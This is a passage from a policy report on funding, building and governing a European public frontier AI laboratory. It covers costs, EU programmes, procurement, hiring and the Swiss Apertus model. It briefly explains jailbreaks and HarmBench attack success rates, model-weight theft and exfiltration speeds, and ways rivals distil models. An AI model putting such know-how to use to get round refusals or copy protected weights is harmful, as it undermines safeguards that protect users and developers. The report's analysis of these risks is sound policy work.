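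Anthropic disclosed about US$895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a filing of 2 November. That is thirteen times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Counts based on the October filing were lower. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives up to US$567 billion for compute, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly US$800 billion. The counts presumably differ in which contracts they include, but all of them imply that Anthropic's suppliers expect it to become several times larger.

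### A yearly budget for each way of competing

A public laboratory wouldn't need Anthropic's sales force, and it could leave most of the work of running its models for users to others by publishing the weights. The budgets below therefore start with research compute and add staff, data and a modest public service. They assume 2026 costs, a price of US$2 per H100-hour and an exchange rate of €1 = US$1.14.

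| € million a year | Research compute | Staff | Data | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best model, low | 13,000 | 500 | 200 | 50 | 14,000 |
| Match the best model, high | 22,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 27,000 |
| Stay six months behind, low | 430 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 620 |
| Stay six months behind, high | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,400 | 13,000 |
| Lead in one respect, low | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
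| Lead in one respect, high | 175 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 365 |

To match the best model, the laboratory would have to spend about as much on research compute as a leading company. Epoch AI estimates that research accounted for half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, so the low figure is half of Anthropic's likely compute bill for 2026 and the high figure is half of OpenAI's. Anthropic's research share may be smaller now that it has so many customers.

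The high budget for staying six months behind assumes that the laboratory uses compute no more efficiently than the leaders, so it needs about 45% of OpenAI's research compute. The low budget assumes that it uses an eleventh of the leader's compute for its final training run, as Moonshot may have done with Kimi K2.5, and three times as much as that run for experiments.

A laboratory that wants to lead in one respect can choose how much to spend. The low budget pays for 5 million GPU-hours a year, over three times what Tilde used for TildeOpen. The high one pays for 100 million, the same as EFAI's planned allocation.

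The staff figures are guesses, ranging from 40 people at €150,000 each to 3,000 people at €1 million each, including taxes and benefits. The higher figure is far above ministry salaries, but the leading companies pay many researchers more than that. Data costs cover licences, examples written by experts and practice tasks for agents, and they can be large. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than US$1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces for training agents. The serving column assumes 10 million users and ranges from €50 million if they ask ordinary questions to €1.4 billion if they run agents.

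EFAI's resources of perhaps €400 million a year would be enough to lead in one respect but are only about two thirds of the lowest budget for staying six months behind the frontier.

#### What happens in the second year

All these budgets except the last pair have to grow quickly to keep up with the leaders' spending, though that spending probably can't keep tripling or quadrupling for long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest US$770 billion this year and over US$1 trillion in 2027, an increase of roughly a third. If OpenAI and Anthropic each tripled their spending every year while total investment grew at that pace, they would soon need most of the world's new data centres.

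Suppose instead that the low budget for matching the best model doubles each year and the high one triples. A laboratory that started in 2027 would then spend:

low: 28 + 56 + 112 ≈ €200 billion over three years

high: 81 + 243 + 729 ≈ €1,050 billion over three years

Schnitzer and her co-authors estimate €800 billion, near the top of this range. CFG's estimate of €30–35 billion is far below the range. In 2026 the EU could fund even the high budget with about 0.15% of its GDP, so the first year depends on political will. By 2029 it would take nearly 4%, more than most member states spend on defence.

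CFG's figure looks much better as a budget for following the leaders. The most important assumption in these budgets is how much compute a follower needs compared with the leaders. Three years would cost about €9 billion if following is as cheap as it seems to have been for Moonshot and the cost doubles each year, but could cost about €500 billion if a follower needs as much compute for each step as the leaders do.

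### Announced, hoped for and committed

European leaders have announced sums that sound large enough for some of this. Little of the money is firm.

| | Announced | Firm so far | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion | No published total | Data centres, AI companies, businesses adopting AI |
| AI Gigafactories (part of InvestAI) | €10 billion public, €20 billion private | About €1 billion from the EU | Computing time |
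| RAISE | €107 million | €107 million | AI for science |
| Industrial AI project of 19 states | Over €10 billion | State aid still awaiting approval in September 2026 | Industrial technology |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | Nothing | Shares in companies |

#### InvestAI and the gigafactories

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025. Private investors and companies had pledged €150 billion through the EU AI Champions Initiative, and the EU was to add €50 billion. In Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025), a spokesperson for the industry association DigitalEurope described the EU's share as "none of it fresh". The first EU contributions were to come from existing programmes.

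The plan was to raise the €200 billion over five years. If all of it arrived, that would be €40 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic alone now spends on compute. Most of it would go to projects unrelated to frontier training, such as AI tools for factories. Bálint Pataki, a researcher at CFG, welcomed the sum as the right order of magnitude for a place at the table, but told Science|Business that Europe shouldn't try to remake ChatGPT.

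The gigafactories are the part of InvestAI most useful for training. Their €10 billion of public money combines EU and national contributions. According to McNeil, the Commission "would like" this to draw in another €20 billion from private investors, so two thirds of the often-quoted €30 billion is money it hopes to raise. The €10 billion of public money is separate from an older €10 billion for supercomputers and the smaller AI Factories between 2021 and 2027.

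#### Science and industry

RAISE, the virtual research institute, has a small budget. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* reports €107 million from Horizon Europe, for research on subjects such as cancer and the climate. The Commission also plans to double Horizon Europe's yearly AI spending to more than €3 billion. That is about five times the lowest budget for staying six months behind the frontier, so the EU will soon be spending enough on AI research to attempt it. But the EU divides the money among many grants, and the universities that receive them would object strongly if one laboratory took a fifth of it.

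The industrial AI project is an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI). Governments propose a joint project to subsidise their own companies, and the Commission decides whether the subsidies comply with EU competition rules. The money is mostly national because each government funds its own companies. Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, reports that more than €10 billion is to go to industrial technology. On 16 September, eleven of the nineteen states were only starting to notify the Commission informally of their planned subsidies, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Το πρώτο Σημαντικό Έργο Κοινού Ευρωπαϊκού Ενδιαφέροντος για την AI*.

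Some of this money could pay for general-purpose models. Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* (2025) says the German call for ideas includes foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many uses. But the call emphasises robots, autonomous production and materials research, and a company could apply with a project of just over €50 million.

#### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

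On 25 November 2026 the Commission proposed a €50 billion fund to buy stakes in European companies. According to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026), the fund would make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than existing EU schemes. The European Innovation Council can already invest up to €30 million in a company and the new Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, but these amounts are too small to help much with building a gigawatt data centre.

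The €50 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called it a "starting point" (*European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026)). The fund might borrow some of the money and pay part of its profits into the EU budget, according to a June outline described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Technological sovereignty*. The Scaleup Europe Fund suggests how much the EU itself might contribute. The Commission has promised €1 billion of that fund's €5 billion target, according to the European Innovation Council.

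The fund would also cover quantum computing and every other technology that the EU considers critical. Spread over seven years, €50 billion is about €7 billion a year for all of them. Because the fund would buy shares, it couldn't invest in a nonprofit like EFAI, which has none to sell. It could invest in Mistral, or in a company that EFAI's researchers founded.

#### Why nobody can add the sums up

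A simple sum of the announced figures in the table is about €290 billion, which counts the gigafactories twice. Firm funding comes to about €1.1 billion. No one knows how much the EU already spends on AI, which would be needed to calculate a better total.

In *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for Open Future, Warso and Keseru (2026) tried to trace AI spending through the EU's budget but found no common label for it. A regional development grant for an AI project, for example, appears under digitalisation or innovation. The European Court of Auditors recommended a common label in 2024, but the Commission rejected the idea as too costly and burdensome, and the member states' governments supported the Commission.

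Public disclosure also depends on who handles the money. The Commission publishes the recipient and amount of each grant it pays directly. When the European Investment Fund invests EU-backed money through private funds, it discloses which companies benefit but not how much each received.

Warso and Keseru also found that the Commission had presented an existing funding goal as a new milestone under its Apply AI Strategy. The goal, set in 2018, was to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from two programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe.

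The word "mobilise" also makes funding figures hard to interpret, because the total usually includes money that others might invest. The second European Tech Champions Initiative, a public fund that invests in other funds, has €1.25 billion committed, a target of €15 billion and a projected total of up to €80 billion. A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures, although the largest is 64 times the smallest.

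The study covers only EU-level money, and national governments may have committed more to their own projects. But EFAI's founders have not settled each state's share, so there is no sign that the study left out a national budget for a frontier laboratory.

### Donors and customers

Donors can decide quickly, accept a high risk of failure and offer researchers more than civil-service pay scales allow. Kyutai and LawZero both started with donations, before any government would have given them that much money. Philanthropy is well suited to testing a new idea or building a model that leads in one respect.

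Philanthropy cannot easily pay for a place near the frontier. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest, planned to spend about US$9 billion in 2026 on all its work, including vaccines and farming. That is a little over half of the low budget for matching the best model. An endowment of about €15 billion that earned 4% a year could cover the lowest budget for staying six months behind, but only for the first year, because the bill would double in the second.

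The largest new donors may be people who own shares in AI companies. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic recorded about US$2 billion in charges for matching donations, according to Sacra. That is more than the whole first phase of EFAI. If a laboratory meant to reduce reliance on these companies' models depended on such gifts, its income would rise and fall with their share prices.

Anthropic's customers, by contrast, now pay for nearly all its research, with revenue covering 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised US$141 billion from investors and still had US$131 billion. When a better model brings in more customers, Anthropic can use their money to train the next one without anyone having to vote on the funding.

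A laboratory without sales has to ask its funders for each budget increase. If its compute bill doubled, ministers would have to double its grant or take the money from something else, perhaps in an election year. The laboratory also can't borrow against future income, so a chip supplier or data centre owner would want a government guarantee before signing a long contract.

EFAI also cannot pay its suppliers with shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examined an OpenAI income statement with costs of US$34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, which is also an investor in OpenAI. Microsoft accepted some of the risk because it would share in the profit. AMD has joined EFAI as a partner, but EFAI has no profit to share with it.

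A public laboratory could sell its models, but Schnitzer and her co-authors warn that a laboratory that follows the frontier earns little. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They have still stayed fairly close to the frontier, which is the best reason to think that following it might be affordable.

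### Catching up for less

Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, and by February 2025 it had a frontier model, Grok 3. It raised about US$12 billion in 2024 alone. Its success shows that a new laboratory can reach the frontier in under two years if it has enough money, but is little evidence that one could do so cheaply.

The Chinese companies are better evidence. Z.ai and MiniMax published their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Z.ai spent about US$220 million on research and development in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax about US$180 million in the first nine months. DeepSeek's servers cost it US$300–400 million a year, if SemiAnalysis was right about their price and they last four or five years. All these sums are below or close to the €620 million in the low budget for following, but they are at least a year old, and Chinese engineers cost less than the people EFAI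 would have to hire.

For that money, the best Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. In the first part of 2026, the gap between the best open and closed models averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on private tests, but a model even ten months behind the frontier would be much better than anything a European public programme has released.

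Besides skipping experiments that others have published, followers can save money by waiting. If better methods keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a US$1.3 billion training run will cost about US$170 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. The resulting model would be two years behind the frontier, but a hospital satisfied with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 could have its equal in 2028 for an eighth of the price.

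#### When AI does the research

This pattern may not last, because the leading companies now use their own models to speed up research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

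OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models.

Suppose the leaders now advance twice as fast and a follower that was six months behind continues at the old speed. After a year, the follower will be a full year behind, and the gap will keep growing. To prevent this, the follower has to double the speed of its own research too.

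A European programme could buy some of that speed by paying for its researchers to use AI. The median OpenAI researcher used US$2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about US$600,000 over 250 working days. Giving 300 European researchers the same would cost about €160 million a year and add a quarter to the lowest budget for following the frontier. But they would be using models on sale to everyone, while OpenAI's researchers can use newer ones that it hasn't released. The programme would also depend on the companies it was trying to depend on less. Running an open-weight model on its own chips would avoid that dependence, but its researchers would have a weaker assistant.

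So far, published measurements show no clear widening of the gap. Raschka measured 93 days in December 2026, about the same as at the start of the year, although he used different tests from Epoch AI. But the acceleration is recent, and comparisons of released models would miss a lead in unreleased ones. Anthropic expects the effect to grow. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

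#### What others can cut off

Followers also need chips and, often, outputs from the leaders' models to train on. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. The US government treats Europe much better than China, but it could impose a similar rule on Europe, which would affect a European follower just as quickly.

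The leading companies can also make distillation harder. They forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competitor, and they can close accounts that send suspiciously many questions. They can also hide the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. A secretive start-up might try to get around these obstacles, but a laboratory that belongs to seven governments could hardly break a supplier's contract routinely.

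EFAI could instead train on the outputs of open-weight models, where the licence allows, but the delays add up. If the best open model is three months behind the frontier when EFAI starts, and EFAI takes six months to train and test its own, EFAI's model will be nine months behind when it is released, unless it improves on the open model. If Moonshot releases a new model only once a year, EFAI could spend much of that year training on the outputs of an old one.

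## Whether public bodies can run a frontier laboratory

A public laboratory with enough money would still have to buy chips, hire staff and train a model before the leading laboratories moved further ahead. Some people who want Europe to compete think this would be harder than finding the money. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki call late infrastructure a chronic problem within the EU and warn that companies could easily outcompete a public project for researchers. Both work at CFG, which wants such a project to go ahead.

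### Buying computers

The AI Gigafactories are the best current test of how fast the EU can buy computing power on a large scale.

- February 2025: Von der Leyen announced the plan.
- June 2025: An informal call for ideas had produced 77 proposals from 16 member states, by the European Commission's count. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* reported that the formal call would follow by the end of the year and that construction could start in 2026.
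- July 2025: An amendment to EuroHPC's founding regulation, which it needed before it could support gigafactories, entered the legislative process (EUbusiness gives the date).
- December 2025: The Commission and the European Investment Bank agreed to work together on financing. The call had slipped to January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*.
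- January 2026: The Council adopted the amendment.
- April 2026: Bertuzzi and Crofts (2026), in *EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks*, warned that the plan might stall. Bidding was due to start in May but slipped to July.
- 30 July 2026: EuroHPC opened the call, with a deadline of 12 November.
- 22 October 2026: Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December.
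- 5 November 2026: EuroHPC JU gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 but kept 3 December for large ones. It also discarded everything already in the submission system, so bidders had to enter their documents again.

The schedule matters more than the lack of bids in October, which means little because companies often submit large tenders in the last few days. In July EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) accordingly gave mid-2028 as the opening date. The deadline for the medium sites is now twelve weeks later, so some of them may not open until the end of 2028. Expansion to full size can take another year once the next EU budget provides the money.

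Procurement rules in the narrow sense explain only a small part of this. EuroHPC originally gave companies three and a half months to write a bid of up to 300 pages, with evidence on land, permits and grid connections, which isn't unreasonable for a site costing €4–5 billion. But nearly eighteen months had passed before anyone could bid. For the first eleven, EuroHPC lacked the legal power to support gigafactories. Governments also had to agree on who would pay, whereas a company needs only one board to approve the spending. Under the tender rules, EuroHPC cannot select a site until its host state has firmly committed its share of the money, so unfinished national budgets delayed the medium sites again in November.

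The wait also discouraged bidders. Before the call opened, The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that about 70 companies had been interested but only about ten groups still seemed likely to bid. The Schwarz Group, whose technology arm is now a founding partner of EFAI, had become less interested because the process was long and complex. It is building its own data centre south of Berlin without waiting for a subsidy.

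#### How fast others build

In 2024 SpaceXAI installed 100,000 H100 chips in an empty factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, and doubled the number in another 92. It did this partly by running gas turbines that initially had no air-quality permits, which a European government could hardly do. Projects in Europe are slower but still ahead of the gigafactories. The Good Lobby (2026) lists a site for 100,000 chips at Narvik in Norway, whose backers expected the first chips to run by the end of 2026, and one at Sines in Portugal that is to grow from 12,000 chips in early 2026 to more than 66,000 by late 2027.

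Public bodies can build a supercomputer quickly. The British government announced Isambard-AI in September 2023, and the University of Bristol had the whole machine running 22 months later, in July 2025. JUPITER took 39 months, from EuroHPC's choice of Jülich as its host in June 2022 to its inauguration in September 2025. JUPITER is several times larger, so the comparison isn't exact, but Isambard-AI also needed only one government's money and approval.

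#### Ways round the rules

Procurement law still causes problems for a public laboratory that trains models. A public buyer must describe what it wants before it sees the offers, let losing bidders challenge the result, and keep later changes to the contract within narrow limits. If researchers find halfway through the year that their new architecture needs chips with twice the memory, the laboratory may have to run a new tender.

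Whether EFAI will face these rules depends on how its founders set it up. Under the EU's procurement directive, a body that serves the general interest has to follow them if public authorities provide most of its funding, supervise its management or appoint more than half of its board. The states' computing time could be worth more than the €800 million that EFAI's private partners have promised, and that alone would bring EFAI under the rules. To keep it exempt, the states would also have to appoint no more than half of its board.

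A cleaner solution is to give the laboratory a legal form that lets it write its own purchasing rules. CERN does this as an international organisation. A European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form the EU created in 2009 for shared scientific facilities, can also do it. In 2022, the British Parliament exempted ARIA, the country's new agency for high-risk research, from procurement regulations. Each exemption removes a safeguard against waste and favouritism, so auditors would need to examine the contracts afterwards.

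EFAI's member states could also buy time for it under the gigafactory contracts, which are designed to let public authorities order more later without a new competition. EuroHPC will adjust the price of later orders like this:

new price = 0.8 × old price × change in inflation index × change in compute price index + 0.2 × old price

If inflation adds 10% and the market price of computing halves, the public price falls to 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 64% of the old one. The public would then pay more than the market rate, but this could be better for a laboratory in a hurry than spending a year on another tender.

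### Sharing the work

When several countries pay for a project, each usually wants some of the work at home. The European Space Agency makes this a rule, awarding contracts to each country's companies roughly in proportion to what its government pays in. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing the rule out because it spreads work across too many suppliers and contracts don't always go to the best ones.

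The gigafactory programme has some of the same features. EuroHPC expects its seven sites to be in at least seven member states. A bid with 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another would count as a large gigafactory, although neither site would have the 100,000 chips that the name suggests. The Next Web quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as complaining that the programme is "thought at a national level, which is completely stupid". His company would benefit from the larger European projects he prefers, but he is right that seven separate sites are much less useful for one training run than one site with the same total number of chips.

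Companies are themselves partly correcting the division of effort between countries. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton. A regional bid is better than several national ones, though the five firms have to agree on how to divide the work.

#### Airbus and CERN

People who think Europe can catch up in AI by pooling its resources often cite Airbus. French and German companies founded it in 1970, when American firms dominated the market for large airliners, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Governments lent it much of the money for new aircraft on generous terms. By the early 2000s it was selling about as many airliners as Boeing.

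That took some thirty years, and an airliner stays on sale for decades. Airbus could also split the work by part, with wings from Britain and sections of the fuselage from Germany. A model is harder to divide. One team can prepare the data and another can write the tests, but someone has to choose a single design and a single mixture of text, and thousands of chips then have to work on the same parameters. Dividing the work caused problems even after Airbus became a single company in 2001, following three decades as a consortium. In 2006, wiring made in Hamburg didn't fit the A380s in Toulouse, partly because the two sites used different versions of their design software, and deliveries fell about two years behind.

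CERN avoids much of this by having one site and one director-general. Member states pay in cash according to their national income, and most council decisions need only a majority. When a country's firms win too little of the work, CERN lets them match the lowest price if their own bid was close to it, which is much milder than guaranteeing them a share. CERN shows that many governments can jointly run a large technical organisation well for seventy years. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because particle physicists who want to use the largest accelerator can do so only there.

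#### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 as one of the EU's first two research "flagships", and planned to spend about €1 billion over ten years to simulate the human brain on a computer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it after its leaders dropped much of the research on thinking and behaviour from the core programme. A mediation committee agreed with many of the critics, and in 2015 the project replaced its three-person executive board. When it ended in 2023 it had cost about €600 million and involved more than 150 institutions. It produced useful brain atlases and software but did not simulate the human brain.

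Many neuroscientists thought that nobody knew enough to simulate a brain, and no form of management would have changed that, so the project doesn't show that Europe can't run big research projects. Its structure did make things worse, though. A few people controlled the plan and also had an interest in how the money was divided, and the work was spread across so many institutions that the leaders couldn't easily move people from one problem to another.

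EFAI could repeat part of this mistake if its seven founders each contribute computing time on a national machine and expect a local team in return. Its statutes could prevent that by giving the director control of all staff and computing time, and by letting member states decide by majority. Governments could still appoint and dismiss the director, but they would have to give up the right to a local team. Finance ministers may find that harder to defend than the spending.

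### Pay and hiring

A newly recruited EU official with a degree earns about €6,000 a month before tax and allowances, and the most senior earn more than €20,000. A postdoctoral researcher at a German university typically earns €55,000 to €80,000 a year. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about US$1.5 million per employee that year, on top of salaries. The most sought-after researchers get far more. According to the *New York Times*, Meta offered one 24-year-old about US$250 million over four years.

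*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Canada also loses people to the United States. *Reversing the Brain Drain* (Spicer, Olmstead and Goodman, 2018) found that two thirds of the software engineers among recent graduates of three leading Canadian universities were working abroad. That figure is old and covers few AI researchers, but the American salaries that attracted those graduates have risen a lot since. Reddel and Pataki cite a study that found that 55% of top AI talent was in the United States and Britain.

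Counts of AI researchers by country overstate Europe's position, because American companies also hire researchers there. Google DeepMind employs hundreds of researchers in London, and Meta and Google have laboratories in Paris. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three well-known researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office to open its own office there, and about six months later Meta hired all three. A public laboratory in Zurich would have had to outbid Google, OpenAI and Meta for these researchers, but would not have had to persuade them to move. Mistral's three founders all came from American-owned laboratories in Paris, two from Meta's and one from Google DeepMind's.

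#### What the British institute managed

Britain's AI Security Institute has the best record of any government body at competing for such people. It began in April 2023 as a task force with £100 million in funding, chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth. About a year later it had more than 30 technical researchers. Its recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI.

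The institute used an allowance for technical skills to pay more than normal civil-service rates. Its job advertisements for the most senior technical posts have offered a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, for a total of £145,000. The allowance more than doubles the normal pay without changing the pay scale for everyone else, but the total is still only about an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award.

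People took a large pay cut to work at the institute, where they got early access to unreleased models, direct access to ministers and safety work that many of them thought urgent. However, the institute tests models that companies have built, so it doesn't need hundreds of engineers to keep a training run going, and a good evaluator can return to a company after two years without disrupting one. Its example is more encouraging for LawZero than for a laboratory that wants to match GPT-6.2 Astra.

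#### Whether mission and freedom can replace money

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers made to the same biologists. Employers that let them publish and follow their own research interests offered roughly a quarter less pay. If the same discount applied to AI, a public laboratory could compete with a company that offered a third more, but most people would still choose a company that offered eight times as much.

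Mission seems to matter inside the industry too. In its 2025 report on technology workers, the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Many people attribute this to Anthropic's emphasis on safety. But Anthropic also pays very well, so the finding suggests that mission can sway engineers choosing between two high-paying employers, not that it can make up for a low salary.

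Computing power attracts academics. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed researchers and found that a typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs. EFAI's planned hours would give each of 300 researchers about 38 chips running all year. That would be a very good offer for a professor in Warsaw or Helsinki, but a step down for someone at OpenAI. EFAI should therefore be able to hire good scientists from universities fairly easily. It will have more difficulty hiring the few people who have run a training job on tens of thousands of chips, and it probably needs about a dozen of them.

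It could pay high salaries to just those few people. German law normally forbids publicly funded organisations to pay more than the state does, but since 2012 it has let several research organisations, including Max Planck and Fraunhofer, pay more with private money. A 2023 law also loosened the restriction for SPRIND. If EFAI spent half of its €160 million a year in private contributions on salaries, it could employ 200 people at an average cost of €400,000, provided the partners pay in cash. A nonprofit in Canada, such as LawZero, can already set its own salaries and is limited mostly by its budget.

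Keeping researchers is a separate problem. Several of Kyutai's left to start a company once they had something investors wanted. EFAI's founders say they want the laboratory to produce new companies, so they have little reason to object to such departures, but they should expect to lose some of their best people just after a success.

### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, which a thief could copy over a 10-gigabit connection in under seven minutes. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than four days, during which someone might notice it.

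*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and sets out five levels of security. They think laboratories can't yet defend against the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and would need help from governments to do so. Companies have trouble preventing even much simpler thefts. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI secrets by copying files to a personal account.

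Public supercomputers are harder to secure, because thousands of outside scientists log in from their own universities. In May 2020 attackers used stolen logins to break into machines in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, including some at Jülich, apparently to mine cryptocurrency. Several centres had to shut out their users for days. If EFAI trained on seven such national machines, it would have to protect copies of its work in seven places.

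The gigafactories will probably be more secure. The tender requires each operator to screen all users of the site, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of it, and a public body must approve access by foreign organisations that raise security concerns. But operators don't have to be able to handle classified information, so a model that governments wanted to keep secret might need a separate building.

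Vetting staff could also take months. Each country handles its own security clearances, so a laboratory with seven founding states would depend on several agencies with different standards. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands addressed this problem for uranium enrichment in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, which set common secrecy rules for their joint centrifuge project. Those rules did not stop A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, from taking centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A similar treaty for AI would have to cover suppliers and computing centres as strictly as the laboratory itself.

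How much security a programme needs depends on what it plans to do with the model. EUROPA intends to publish its weights, so a thief would get them only a few months early, and its developers should worry more about somebody secretly altering the training data. A laboratory that kept its best model private would need strong security from the first day of training. Reddel and Pataki suggest open research around a protected core. That is sensible, but researchers in the core would lose much of the freedom to publish that had persuaded them to accept lower pay.

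## How an ethics mandate changes the work

An ethics mandate probably doesn't hinder a developer much while it is training a model. The mandate becomes a greater constraint later, when the model is good enough to be dangerous or the developer has to raise billions to train the next one.

An ethics mandate is a binding instruction to put legality, safety, openness or the public interest ahead of capability or revenue. It must specify which texts a team may train on, what the team must publish and test, whether anyone may download the weights, and which uses are forbidden. Apertus, the Swiss open model, is the best European example because its developers have published nearly everything they did. Some of their rules come from law and others are their own, so Apertus is better evidence of what developers give up by following such rules than of how a government would enforce them.

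### Apertus, from web crawl to release

EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. Training the larger version took 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. Renting that much computing time would cost about US$12 million. At peak, the team was using more than a third of the Alps supercomputer, and few public teams in Europe have had comparable computing power.

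The Apertus team's strictest rule was to delete text from websites that block AI crawlers, even if the text was collected before the block. A website can list the automated crawlers it refuses in a file called robots.txt. Most dataset builders either ignore this file or follow only the version in place on the day of the crawl, so a newspaper that began blocking AI crawlers in 2024 will still have its 2019 articles in the training data. The Apertus team collected the January 2025 versions of these files from up to two million of the largest websites and applied them to crawls going back to 2013, deleting any text the files blocked. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. If a site had no readable file, the team kept its text.

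The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. The filter matches only those patterns, so names and street addresses stay in. In nine languages, the team removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic, though it exempted some collections that others had already filtered.

#### How to stop a model reciting

A model can learn to recite the texts that remain. To prevent this, the developers used a method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training scores the model on its prediction of every token, but Goldfish loss skips about one token in 50:

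loss = −(1 / number of scored tokens) × sum over scored tokens of log P(token | preceding text)

Whether a token is skipped depends on a hash of the 50 tokens before it. A hash function always turns the same input into the same number, so if a passage appears 100 times in the training data, the same tokens are skipped each time, and the model never learns them from that passage. A 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens. If the model could guess each one correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 1,000 attempts.

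Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times. On average, the model reproduced them hardly better than passages they had not planted. But it reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages almost word for word, including poems by Keats and parts of the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts with different line breaks, which change the preceding 50 tokens and move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the words hidden in another. It could probably memorise popular song lyrics in the same way.

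#### Values and refusals

The team wrote a charter of eleven principles meant to reflect Swiss values, such as preventing harm and respecting human agency. In a survey, an average of 97% of the people who had an opinion agreed with each principle, which isn't surprising for principles this general. The developers then used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge how well thousands of possible answers to controversial questions fitted the charter.

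The developers chose not to train Apertus to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Anyone who has the weights can remove such training, so the developers left this protection to whoever runs the model. The HarmBench scores below, which give the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, reflect this choice. OLMo 2, from the American nonprofit Ai2, also comes with its training data and code. The other two models come with only their weights.

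| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
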